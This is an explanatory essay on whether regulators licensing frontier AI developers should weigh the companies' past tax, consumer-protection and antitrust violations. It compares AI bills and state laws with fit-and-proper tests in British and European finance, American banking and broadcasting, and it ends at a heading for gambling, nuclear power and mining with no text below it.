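# Should a company's tax, consumer-protection and antitrust record count in deciding whether to trust it with frontier AI?

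## What is a fit-and-proper test, and what would it mean for AI developers?

A fit-and-proper test checks whether a firm or a person has the honesty, competence and finances to run a business that needs official permission. British regulators apply one to banks and financial advisers, and England has versions for football club owners and the board members of hospital trusts. The test covers the applicant as well as the product, so regulators consider past conduct. The US government has recently started to control when companies may release their most capable AI models. That raises the question of whether officials should judge the companies in a similar way and, if so, whether they should count past violations of tax, consumer-protection and antitrust law.

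Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, each want to release a new model, and both models pass the same safety tests with the same scores. But three years ago, a court found that Birch had kept customer conversations it had promised to delete. Should a regulator treat the two companies differently?

A safety test measures how dangerous a model is, but it covers only one version of the model on the day of the test. Afterwards the company modifies the model, uses it internally, guards the files that contain it (or fails to), and decides what to tell the government. California's frontier AI law relies heavily on what companies report. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to send the state regular summaries of its own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents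 within 15 days of discovering them. New York and Illinois have also built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the three. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but someone still has to detect them. There is a case for treating Birch and Alder alike, since Birch's model tested no worse and a court has already dealt with Birch's lie, but a regulator who knows that Birch lied to its customers might reasonably wonder whether its incident reports are accurate.

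A fit-and-proper test would add to product tests rather than replace them. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a product's licence depends wholly or partly on experiments with that product, as with new medicines. Under such a system, a company with an excellent record should still be refused a licence if its model is dangerous.

### Developers, licences and the decisions at stake

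A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of these companies, includes firms that train models from scratch and firms that significantly extend an existing model, for example by training it further or giving it tools. It excludes companies that only deploy other people's systems, because developers control the systems' basic capabilities. California defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates.

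In practice, few companies develop frontier models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical analysis from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leaders and says that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also developing such models.

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Congress has not required one for releasing an AI model, but the Center for American Progress argues that the United States has de facto licensing, meaning government control over releases that works like a licence. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which took them out of public access. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted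 GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and did not launch it broadly until it received approval in July. Four members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department to explain its legal authority and review process (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise this approach.

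A company's record might also affect decisions other than release. One is whether the company may train models at all. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill that would in effect make AI labs obtain a permit before working on advanced systems. Another is whether the company can win government contracts. The Defense Department was still fighting in court in August 2026 to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Governments can also control access to the specialised chips that training requires, as the United States does with exports to China. Losing a government contract costs a company some revenue, but a frontier developer barred from training models has more or less lost its business. A record bad enough to justify denying a contract may well not be enough to justify a ban on training.

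### Whom the regulator tests, and who has to prove what

British financial regulation is a convenient example because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, publishes its criteria in detail. Its *COND 2.5 Suitability* requires a firm to be fit and proper "having regard to all the circumstances", both when it applies and for as long as it operates. The FCA looks mainly at the firm, but it also considers whether the managers have adequate skills and act with probity, and whether the firm is connected with any other person, including its owners.

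Individuals in senior roles face a separate test, and a regulator can refuse to authorise a firm if one of them fails it. The FCA refused Ashraf Wealth Management's application because the only financial adviser the firm proposed to use had not shown that he was fit and proper (Financial Institutions News, *Tribunal backs FCA refusal of authorisation application on fit and proper grounds*).

A regulator applying a fit-and-proper test to AI developers would have to decide whether to count the record of a developer's whole corporate group. A lab inside a conglomerate may bring decades of litigation over products unrelated to AI, while an independent start-up has only its own short history. Counting the group's record would therefore favour companies for being young, but ignoring it would let a company with a bad record move its AI work into a new subsidiary and apply without that record. The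 FCA's guidance leans towards looking at the group, since it gives a firm's position within one as an example of what the FCA will consider.

As the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* stood in 2011, the applicant had the burden of proof and had to satisfy the regulator that he was fit and proper. The Upper Tribunal explained in *EAK Group Ltd v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) that the FCA must now first show, on the balance of probabilities, why it cannot ensure that the applicant would meet the conditions. It need not prove that the applicant is unfit. If it does show this, the burden moves to the applicant.

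The applicant in that case was a used-car dealer that wanted to offer its customers finance. Its director gave no details of his earlier companies, did not disclose a co-owner, and stopped answering the FCA's questions after falling out with it over a telephone call. The FCA refused the application in June 2024, and the tribunal dismissed the dealer's challenge without requiring the FCA to show that the dealer would have mistreated borrowers.

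This distinction would matter a great deal for frontier AI because the developer holds most of the relevant information. If a regulator had to prove Birch untrustworthy, Birch could make that harder by disclosing very little.

### Three kinds of violation, and how firmly anyone has established them

Consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive or mistreat their customers, as Birch did with its false promise about deleting conversations. Antitrust law, usually called competition law in Europe, protects competition between companies. Two AI developers would break it if they secretly agreed not to undercut each other's prices. A company breaks tax law if, for example, it leaves a foreign subsidiary's income off a return that should include it.

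A regulator judging a company's tax record would first have to separate evasion from avoidance. Evasion is illegal concealment or misstatement. Avoidance reduces a tax bill by lawful or arguably lawful means, such as placing patents in a low-tax country and paying royalties to the subsidiary there. Many ordinary disputes fall between the two. A company takes an aggressive reading of the rules, discloses it, and loses in court. It then owes more tax, and perhaps a penalty, but it has not hidden anything. Newspaper totals of what a company "should have paid" often combine all three.

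A violation can also be a crime or a civil breach. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant generally needs to show only that the claim is more likely than not to be true, so an acquittal does not settle the matter for a licensing authority. In 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) refused a firm's application because it thought that a Mr Ladele had probably taken part in fraud, although a criminal court had acquitted him. He denied any involvement and challenged the refusal in the Upper Tribunal (*Abi Fol Consulting Ltd v FCA*).

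An adjudicated violation is a breach that a court or tribunal has found. Many cases end before that in a settlement without admission, where the company pays or promises to change its conduct but admits nothing, and no court rules on whether it broke the law. Settlements are difficult for any test of this kind because ignoring them lets a rich company buy a clean record, while counting them in full punishes a company that settled a weak case because fighting it would have cost more. The FCA's *FIT 2 Main assessment criteria*, which covers individuals, lists settlements in civil proceedings alongside adverse findings as matters the regulator considers. For firms, the regulator weighs both the outcome of an investigation and the firm's part in the events. A settlement can therefore count as evidence, but how much it proves remains open.

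### Three things "trust" might mean

People who say that a company with a bad record cannot be trusted with powerful AI may doubt its competence to do the work safely, its honesty with regulators, including when the truth is embarrassing, or its willingness to obey rules that cost money. For an AI developer, obeying such rules could mean delaying a launch for weeks to finish an evaluation while a competitor releases its model.

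The FCA's criteria for individuals cover all of these. Competence has its own heading, and under honesty and integrity the regulator asks both whether a person has been "candid and truthful" with regulators and whether he is ready to comply with legal requirements. A person can have one of these qualities and lack another. The tribunal that ruled against the car dealer found its director "completely transparent and candid" as a witness, but he was unwilling to go along with a process he resented. Lewis Silkin's *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA decision notice rejecting application for approval* (2024) describes the reverse case of a Mr Kalaris, who wanted approval as a chief executive. The tribunal found that he had been dishonest in two interviews with the regulator about events during his time at Barclays, and added that one dishonest interview would have led to the same result.

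Tax evasion comes closest to lying to a safety regulator, since a tax return is a statement to a public authority. Deceiving consumers is also dishonest, but a company that lies to customers, who rarely have inspectors or the power to demand documents, might still be careful with officials who do. Price-fixing mainly bears on willingness to follow rules, because the companies knew the rule would cost them money and broke it. These violations usually have little bearing on competence, but if a violation came from sloppy systems rather than a decision, it may bear only on competence.

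Lawful tax avoidance is the hardest conduct to assess under a fit-and-proper test. The company has obeyed the rule but may have defeated its purpose, and that habit would be worrying if AI safety rules turn out to have many gaps. Guernsey's financial regulator, the GFSC, notes in *Fit and Proper Persons* (2024) that a person can lack integrity without being dishonest. But that point falls well short of justifying marking a company down for following the law as written.

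In 2014 Britain's FCA banned Jonathan Burrows, a former investment manager, for misconduct outside his regulated work. He had knowingly and repeatedly failed to buy a ticket for his whole train journey to work. *The UK Regulatory Approach to Non-Financial Misconduct* (2023), a review by the law firm Covington, notes that the ban caused some consternation because he had not directly affected any client, colleague or market. The FCA reasoned that he lacked honesty and integrity, and that it did not much matter where he had shown this. Anyone who accepts that reasoning will find it easy to count a developer's tax fraud, but those who think the FCA overreached will want a closer link between the offence and the responsibility of developing frontier AI.

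### Four ways a record could count

Deciding that Birch's record is relevant does not yet decide what to do about it. There are roughly four options, from harshest to mildest.

- Automatic exclusion. The law lists certain violations and bars any company that has committed one within a look-back period, the number of years for which a past violation still counts. Debarment, a formal and time-limited ban on receiving government contracts, can work this way. The regulator's only discretion is a waiver, a decision to lift the ban in a particular case.
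- A presumption that the company must rebut. Birch starts from "no" and has to argue its way to "yes", perhaps by showing that it has replaced the managers responsible and deleted the data. American chip policy used this form for a different purpose: until January 2026, as Lawfare reports, officials reviewed exports of certain advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", and then moved to case-by-case review.
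- Added conditions. Birch may release its model, but an outside auditor has to check its incident reports, or a named executive has to sign them.
- Closer inspection. Birch gets the same permission as Alder on the same terms, and inspectors visit more often.

Under automatic exclusion, everyone knows the rule beforehand and nobody can lobby for a kinder reading of it, at least as long as there are no waivers. But it ignores circumstances. The FCA does not automatically exclude individuals even for criminal convictions. It considers how serious the offence was, how the person explains it, how relevant it is to the role, how long ago it happened and whether the person has reformed. These factors suit a presumption much better than automatic exclusion, because an applicant could use them to rebut the presumption. Kalaris did badly on the last factor because, according to Lewis Silkin's account,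 he showed no remorse and made no attempt at rehabilitation.

A regulator needs weaker evidence to impose conditions or inspections on a company than to exclude it. Before excluding Birch, the regulator should be fairly confident that the old deception helps predict how Birch will handle a dangerous model. A suspicion is enough to justify sending Birch an extra inspector, because if the suspicion is wrong, the main loss is some staff time on both sides. But these milder measures only work if the regulator has inspectors to send and those inspectors can recognise a misleading safety report.

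## Do AI laws and proposals look at a developer's past conduct?

Most AI laws and proposals do not take a developer's past conduct into account. Rules for frontier AI mainly concern how dangerous a model is and whether its developer follows safety procedures, so a judgment against a company for tax fraud or price-fixing would rarely affect whether it may train or release a model. The clearest exception is a 2023 Senate bill that would have let a federal commission shut down a large technology company for repeatedly breaking the law. A few other rules count past violations, but usually only violations of the same rules.

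### The early licensing proposals

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that governments might eventually need to require a licence to deploy models that could seriously threaten public safety, and perhaps to develop them. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. To get and keep a deployment licence, a company would have to show that it met a set of safety standards. It would have to assess the model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, choose safeguards to match the risk, and watch for new problems after release. A development licence might also require it to protect the model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

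None of these conditions concerns law-breaking outside AI safety. The authors did want regulators to be able to exclude the worst offenders against the AI rules from the market. Their example is a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars of damage, and ignores explicit instructions from the regulator. The regulator would be judging that company only on its record under the AI rules, so conduct like Birch's broken promise to delete customer conversations would not count.

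Licensing checks are broader in the industries that Anderljung and colleagues cite as models. In banking, British regulators apply a fit-and-proper test. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold certain dangerous germs and toxins, requires security checks to keep possible bad actors away from them. Anderljung and colleagues note in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity that carries it out, but they do not choose between the two.

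Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divided AI development into stages that a government could license separately. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. Smith proposed requiring good information security, thorough evaluation (including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses) and monitoring after release. In one version, regulators could refuse the release licence if the company had trained the model unsafely. They would be checking only how the company trained that model, so a company with many court judgments against it could still get a licence.

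This is a little odd, because Smith's article opens by citing OpenAI's dismissal and reinstatement of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 as evidence that AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves. Yet a badly governed company could in principle meet every condition the article then sets out. The technical problem probably seemed more urgent. Smith described the science of AI evaluation as in its infancy, and a regulator that cannot yet tell whether a model is safe has more pressing work than reviewing its developer's tax record.

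### Regulating the company instead of the model

A company's record would fit more easily into the approach Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They argued that frontier AI rules should apply to companies, and that something like annual spending on AI research, for example $1 billion, should determine which companies are covered.

One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasons is that technical thresholds go out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly used too little computing power to count as a frontier model under the thresholds legislators were then discussing. Their other main reason is that some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than its model's properties. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail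 to vet its employees, or quietly abolish an internal body meant to restrain it. They compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

If the danger depends on how a company runs itself from day to day, then how it has run itself in the past becomes more relevant. The paper does not draw this conclusion. It outlines a range of possible requirements without endorsing any, and none includes a check on past violations. The lightest would have companies disclose their riskiest activities. Intermediate ones might make them appoint a chief risk officer or hire independent safety auditors. Under the strictest, the government would supervise them like nuclear plants, with site licences, constant inspection and security clearances for staff.

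Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would nevertheless solve one problem for anyone who wanted to check a developer's past conduct. A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its research spending among several subsidiaries, and they point out that banking and labour law already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one. A regulator could use the same methods to stop a developer from leaving its record behind in an old subsidiary.

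Other parts of their argument count against using a record. They want a trigger that officials without technical training can apply easily, and annual spending is much easier to establish than trustworthiness. They also warn that if a law applied only to companies whose models had dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. Counting past violations would similarly give companies a reason to conceal breaches, since a breach goes on a company's record only once it is reported or discovered. Unless the regulator gave credit for self-reporting, it would discourage the honesty it was trying to measure.

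### A licence that a company could lose for breaking the law

The strongest provision on past conduct is in the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, a U.S. Senate bill that Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced that July. The bill would have created a federal commission to regulate digital platforms, with an office to license the "dominant" ones, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

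The bill, which was not mainly about AI, would have required dominant platforms to hold a licence. Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, explained that dominance would depend on a platform's monthly users and annual sales, and that the definition of a platform would probably cover generative AI tools as well as social media and online shops. Smaller providers would have had to follow the bill's privacy rules, but even a laboratory with an extremely powerful model would not have needed a licence if it had few customers.

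A company's record would not have mattered when it applied. The office had to license every operator of a dominant platform, but had to refuse a foreign applicant if a national security review found a threat. Conduct became relevant only afterwards, under section 2603, which let the office ask the commission to revoke a licence. The commission then had to consider whether the company had engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that caused significant harm, and whether it had failed to deal with the causes, for example by keeping the executives who oversaw the misconduct.

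The misconduct could be a breach of the bill, or it could be any other illegal conduct that harmed users, employees, shareholders, business partners or the communities where the company did business. Consumer deception fits that list well, and price-fixing usually harms either users or business partners. Tax evasion fits badly because the main victim is the treasury. A lawyer could argue that communities lose the public services the tax would have paid for, but a court might not agree.

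Birch would probably have avoided revocation, because one court finding about undeleted conversations is not repeated misconduct, and Birch could have answered the petition by showing that it had replaced the managers responsible. Even a much worse company could have had about two years before revocation. It could take 180 days to respond to the petition, the commission could take another 180 to rule, and revocation would follow a year after that, or later if the company went to court. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in two years. After revocation, the company would have lost its legal status as a corporation under federal law and could no longer have operated in the United States.

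The clause on misconduct is "subject to" a fourth paragraph that the bill does not contain, so a limit on the power may have been dropped during drafting.

Section 201 used a company's record differently, to decide when its executives had committed a crime. An executive of a dominant platform would have been guilty if he negligently allowed or failed to prevent certain violations of law. Criminal violations counted automatically once the company was convicted or made a deal with prosecutors to avoid conviction. A civil violation normally counted only if it affected the health, safety, finances or personal data of at least 1 percent of the population of the country or of a state. That minimum did not apply if the company had a judgment, a deal with prosecutors or a settlement with a government agency over a different violation in the previous five years.

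Suppose Birch had become a dominant platform under this law and settled a state's complaint about misleading subscription charges. Three years later, a court finds that it broke competition law in a deal affecting a handful of suppliers. The executive who negligently let this happen could go to prison for up to a year, or up to three for a second offence. Without the earlier settlement, he would have committed no crime under this section.

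Under the U.S. Senate bill, the two violations did not have to be similar, and settlements counted even if the company admitted nothing. That seems too broad, because a company large enough to count as dominant deals with many federal and state agencies, and one settlement in five years would not be unusual. For the biggest companies, the rule might have worked more as a general threat to executives than as a test of past conduct.

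Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy group, went further in 2023 and called for a ban on AI development by lawbreakers. This automatic exclusion would stop a company from training models as well as selling them. To apply it, a government would need to decide which offences count and for how long, since late tax filing and bribery both break the law.

### California, New York and Illinois

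None of the three states with frontier AI laws licenses developers, so none can refuse a developer a licence because of a bad record. California's law, SB 53, sets civil penalties for violations of the act itself, which the attorney general enforces. They can reach $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Alder and Birch would send the same kind of risk summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the act does not instruct officials to read Birch's more sceptically.

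New York's RAISE Act gives a developer's record slightly more weight. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only violations of the act count, so a conviction for tax fraud would not raise the maximum. Illinois's SB 315 does not require a judgment about whether the developer is fit to operate either.

California may soon go much further than SB 53. State legislators introduced two bills, AB 1 and SB 27, on 7 December 2026. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. *ASSURE Act* (2026), the announcement of AB 1 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, names two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors.

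In *RTFB*, a commentary on both bills, Mowshowitz (2026) describes AB 1 as SB 53 with real enforcement and evaluators embedded in the companies. AB 1 would lower the computing threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ and treat self-improving AI systems as a catastrophic risk. SB 27, which is more aggressive, would cap the share of computing power that a developer may devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. It might also limit how fast capabilities may advance, and the government would decide how those limits change over time.

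None of these measures depends on whether a company has broken the law before. Both bills contain penalties, which would be the natural place for a rule like New York's on repeat offenders. AB 1's evaluators might make a company's past record less important. If they work inside Birch and can see its tests for themselves, the state has less need to guess from an old court case whether Birch's reports are true.

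### A federal bill that licenses the inspectors

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored in July 2026, would require licences for the independent verification organisations that inspect AI developers, but not for the developers themselves. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire one of these organisations to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The organisation would report at least every six months to a new official in the Commerce Department.

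A verifier applying for a licence would have to show the department that it was independent of the AI industry and submit an adequate plan for its assessments. It could later lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. A developer that ignored the advice could be fined for other breaches of the verification rules, but it would not hold a licence that could be revoked.

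Under the bill, a company with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to register by filing a statement each year in order to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. If the company is privately held, the statement would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. The form does not cover past violations, though Congress could easily add a line for court judgments and settlements. But the bill gives the department no power to reject a complete and truthful form, so the information could only inform officials and perhaps guide their inspections.

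The bill's fines do not rise for repeat offenders either. Most breaches of the reporting and verification rules carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day they continue. The department could order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident, but a consumer-protection judgment does not count as one.

The bill's most drastic power, suspending the development or use of a model, also depends on present danger. The commerce secretary would first have to find that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. If the company asked for a hearing on the provisional order, the secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. Birch's old deception would not be enough to justify a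 suspension, but it might matter indirectly, for example if Birch said it had fixed a fault and the secretary had to decide whether to believe it.

The bill could also prevent states from introducing a fit-and-proper test of their own. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill aims to override. Besides reporting duties, the House bill would override state requirements that a developer obtain certification, registration or "other approval" before training or releasing a model, where the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. It would probably therefore block a state licence that depended on a developer's record. States could still decide which AI they buy, so California could refuse to buy from a company that had cheated its customers.

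### European fines, American chips and an unpublished framework

The EU AI Act requires authorities setting a fine to consider whether other authorities have already fined the company for the same infringement, or under another law for the same conduct. The purpose seems to be to avoid punishing a company twice, rather than to punish repeat offenders more heavily. Authorities may also consider other aggravating circumstances, so a history of violations could still count against a company. Separate rules apply to companies that make general-purpose models, which include frontier models. The European Commission can fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the fine, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, but the rules do not list earlier violations as a separate factor.

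American export rules come closer to a real check on the applicant. Under the "validated end user" programme, the Commerce Department approves a foreign buyer in advance, so that exporters do not need a separate licence for each shipment of controlled goods. The programme has been open to data centres since 2024, making it a possible route for buying advanced AI chips. Officials consider a candidate's past compliance with US export controls, which is relevant because a buyer that has passed controlled goods to someone else may do so again. But the test applies to whoever runs the data centre, which may not be the company developing the model, and it gives officials little guidance on a buyer that has obeyed export law but evaded tax.

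The federal government's current approach to model releases is harder to assess. It includes a June 2026 executive order and a voluntary framework that the government has not published. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials consider only a model's test results or also how much they trust the company. OpenAI's wait for approval of GPT-5.6 suggests that the framework may not be very voluntary in practice. A developer cannot find out from any public document whether an old settlement will count against it, so it has no real chance to argue that the settlement should not count.

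## Which past violations count in finance and other licensed industries?

British and European financial rules name consumer-protection offences, and the European ones also name tax offences. Competition law appears less often, and American broadcasting and nuclear rules mention it mainly for violations connected with the licensed business. Hardly any of these regimes has a fixed look-back period, and most leave the regulator to decide how much an old violation matters.

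### British finance

The FCA may consider any criminal offence by a firm, but under its guidance it gives "particular consideration" to "offences of dishonesty, fraud, financial crime" and offences under many laws, including those on insolvency, money laundering, insider dealing and "consumer protection". The list omits tax and competition law, but tax evasion still falls under it as an offence of dishonesty. Price-fixing could also count, because the FCA considers investigations and enforcement proceedings by other government agencies, including competition authorities.

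An aggressive tax return that fails in court is harder to classify. The company has committed no offence, but it may have broken a government agency's rules, which the FCA can also consider. The FCA then considers the nature of the breach, for example whether the firm "flouted or ignored" a code. A company that disclosed its reading of the law and lost in court has not flouted or ignored the rules.

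The test for firms sets no limit on how old a violation can be. It also covers some "spent" convictions, old convictions that British law normally lets a person leave undisclosed. The statute behind the test makes relevant both the firm's compliance with the FCA's requests for information and "the manner of that compliance". If a company hands over every document, but three months late and only under threat, the FCA can hold the delay against it.

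Individuals face a wider inquiry. Under *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation*, the FCA considers whether a court or regulator has investigated or criticised any business with which a manager has been involved, "whether publicly or privately", so a former employer's record can count in the manager's assessment. This would be awkward in frontier AI. Senior people move between a handful of companies, so a judgment against one laboratory could come up in the vetting of many people who had nothing to do with the violation.

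Under the FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety*, updated in September 2026, misconduct outside a person's regulated work counts if it shows a "material risk" that the person will break financial rules. A "remote or speculative risk" is not enough. Dishonesty always counts, which is the principle the FCA applied to Burrows and his train tickets. Minor breaches that would not matter individually can count if there are enough of them, since they may suggest that the person does not take rules seriously.

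The other reason is public confidence. The FCA may find someone unfit even if there is "little or no risk" that he will repeat the misconduct at work, because letting him stay would reflect badly on the standards of the whole industry. The FCA accepts that firms vetting their own staff may reasonably leave part of this judgment to the regulator, which is better placed to make it. That is sensible, but it also suggests that the criterion is hard to apply.

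Tribunals have been sceptical when the FCA stretches either reason. Mr Frensham was a financial adviser with a criminal conviction unrelated to his clients. The Upper Tribunal found the FCA's attempt to connect the conviction with consumer protection speculative, according to an analysis on JD Supra, a legal news site. He had not abused his clients' trust in the four years since, and the FCA had let him carry on working. He still lost, largely because of his behaviour after his arrest, including what he had failed to tell the regulator.

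### European and American banks

The European rules are the only ones in finance that explicitly mention tax. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issue joint guidelines on who may sit on the board of a bank or investment firm. The EBA lists the 2021 version as in force. Consultation on a revised version closed in May 2026, and it will replace the 2021 version once adopted.

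ESMA's *Consultation Paper on revised joint Guidelines on the assessment of the suitability* (2026) lists the offences that assessors must at least consider. They include "tax offences, whether committed directly or indirectly", and offences under laws on "companies, bankruptcy, insolvency, or consumer protection". The list does not include competition offences. The tax entry expressly covers "unlawful or banned dividend arbitrage schemes", in which traders pass shares around near the dividend date to reduce tax or claim refunds. This wording leaves out schemes that only exploit a gap in the law, which some of the people involved insisted for years was all they were doing.

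A board member counts as reputable unless there are "objective and demonstrable grounds" to think otherwise, a presumption that British applicants do not get. But assessors consider a wide range of possible grounds, including prosecutions still under way, open investigations, credible reports from whistleblowers, and the combined effect of minor incidents. They also ask whether the person has been "transparent, open and cooperative" with the authorities. There is no single look-back period, though assessors must weigh the time since the offence and respect limitation periods in national law.

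ESMA lets small banks use simpler procedures than large ones, but it requires every board member to be honest, whatever the size of the business. An AI regulator might reasonably hold small laboratories to the same standard of honesty as large ones, since a laboratory with fifty employees could in principle train a dangerous model.

These guidelines test people rather than companies. If Birch were a European bank, the court's finding about its customer data would count mainly against the executives who made the promise or failed to keep it, and Birch could solve much of the problem by replacing them. That is a point in favour of the approach if the executives were the cause, but replacing them would change very little if the cause was pressure from the owners to keep the data.

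American law is vaguer. A company needs the Federal Reserve's approval to acquire a bank, and the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* requires the Federal Reserve to consider the "competence, experience, and integrity" of the officers, directors and principal shareholders. Congress did not specify which offences show a lack of integrity, or how recent they must be. In the 1978 First Lincolnwood case, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the Federal Reserve could refuse an application on financial or managerial grounds alone, without finding harm to competition.

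Under the statute, regulators also consider competition, but they look at how the deal would affect the market. An old price-fixing judgment would not necessarily make a bank fail this part of the test, but trying to buy its only local rival could, even if its record were clean. An AI regulator worried about concentrated power might well ask a similar question, but the answer would not depend on a company's record.

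The statute does refer to a record in one narrow case, when a bank wants to expand into another state. The Federal Reserve must then consider the bank's compliance with that state's community reinvestment laws, which encourage banks to lend in the neighbourhoods where they take deposits. An applicant with a poor history may still be approved, but the Federal Reserve must refuse any applicant that does not give adequate assurances that it will provide the information needed to supervise it.

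### Broadcasting

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, has changed which crimes it considers relevant. Federal law lets it ask about an applicant's "character". According to Garland's (2000) appeals court opinion in *Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the FCC had no written policy on what that meant for many years and considered all sorts of conduct, which sometimes led to inconsistent decisions.

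In 1986 the FCC narrowed the test to breaches of its own rules and a few kinds of misconduct elsewhere that suggested an applicant might lie to it or disobey it. These were defrauding a government agency, crimes involving dishonesty, and "broadcast-related violations of antitrust laws" or similar statutes. The FCC counted them only if a court or another body had adjudicated them, though it might act earlier on conduct so bad as to "shock the conscience".

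The narrow version lasted four years. John Dingell, an influential congressman, complained that people convicted of drug offences could get or keep licences, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. In May 1990 the FCC reversed course, according to *FCC Modifies Rule on Criminals, Licenses* (1990), an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times. It decided that "a propensity to comply with the law generally" was relevant, so any felony would count. Dingell's example was odd, because a drug conviction has no obvious connection with whether a station owner files honest reports.

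The change also made more price-fixing convictions count, perhaps unintentionally. A criminal violation of the main American antitrust law is a felony, so a conviction for fixing the price of vitamins, for example, now counts. A civil antitrust judgment still counts only if it concerns the media. The Broadcast Law Blog notes that FCC forms include questions about all felonies, all media-related antitrust violations, fraudulent statements to other parts of government, and findings of discrimination.

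The FCC does not automatically disqualify an applicant for a felony. It considers whether the misconduct was wilful, frequent, recent and serious, whether managers or owners took part, what they did to put it right, whether the wrongdoer has reformed, and how well the company has otherwise followed FCC rules.

*Contemporary Media* concerned whether the FCC could count a crime that had nothing to do with radio. Michael Rice was the sole owner of three companies with five stations in Missouri and Indiana. In 1994 a court convicted him of twelve felonies for sexually abusing five children. After his arrest, his companies had told the FCC that he had "absolutely no managerial, policy, or consultative role" in their affairs. The FCC found that Rice had taken part extensively and that the companies had deliberately misled it. It revoked their licences, although they had a good record of following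 its other rules.

The companies argued that Rice's crimes were unrelated to broadcasting. Garland rejected this because the FCC "relies heavily on the honesty and probity of its licensees" in a largely self-policing system. Any felony was therefore relevant, though not necessarily decisive, and Garland thought the companies' later lies confirmed the connection.

That endorsement is weaker than it sounds because the court was deciding only whether the policy was irrational, not whether it was right. The companies' lies are also only one example, and the case reached court partly because of them. And the companies conceded at the hearing that intentional misrepresentation would justify revocation even without the felonies.

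Two other cases in the opinion show how much can depend on procedure. In the first, the FCC renewed the licences of a company whose owner faced child pornography charges, because the state court had put him on probation without entering a conviction. A rule that counts only adjudicated violations can therefore ignore very serious conduct. In the second, a federal transport regulator revoked a business's licence over its owner's convictions for murder and drug conspiracy, and the court reversed the decision because the regulator had disregarded its own standards. American officials would face a similar difficulty today if they wanted to hold a record against an AI developer under a framework they have not published.

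In March 2026, the FCC allowed a woman with a felony conviction for income tax evasion to transfer her interests in several Wyoming radio stations to her ex-husband, and the stations stayed on air, according to *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2026). The FCC normally blocks transfers while a question about the owner's character is pending, which prevents an unfit owner from simply selling up. It made an exception because the ex-husband had no part in the crime and had a long history of compliance, and because she would receive nothing for her share and would leave the industry.

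### Gambling, nuclear power and mining

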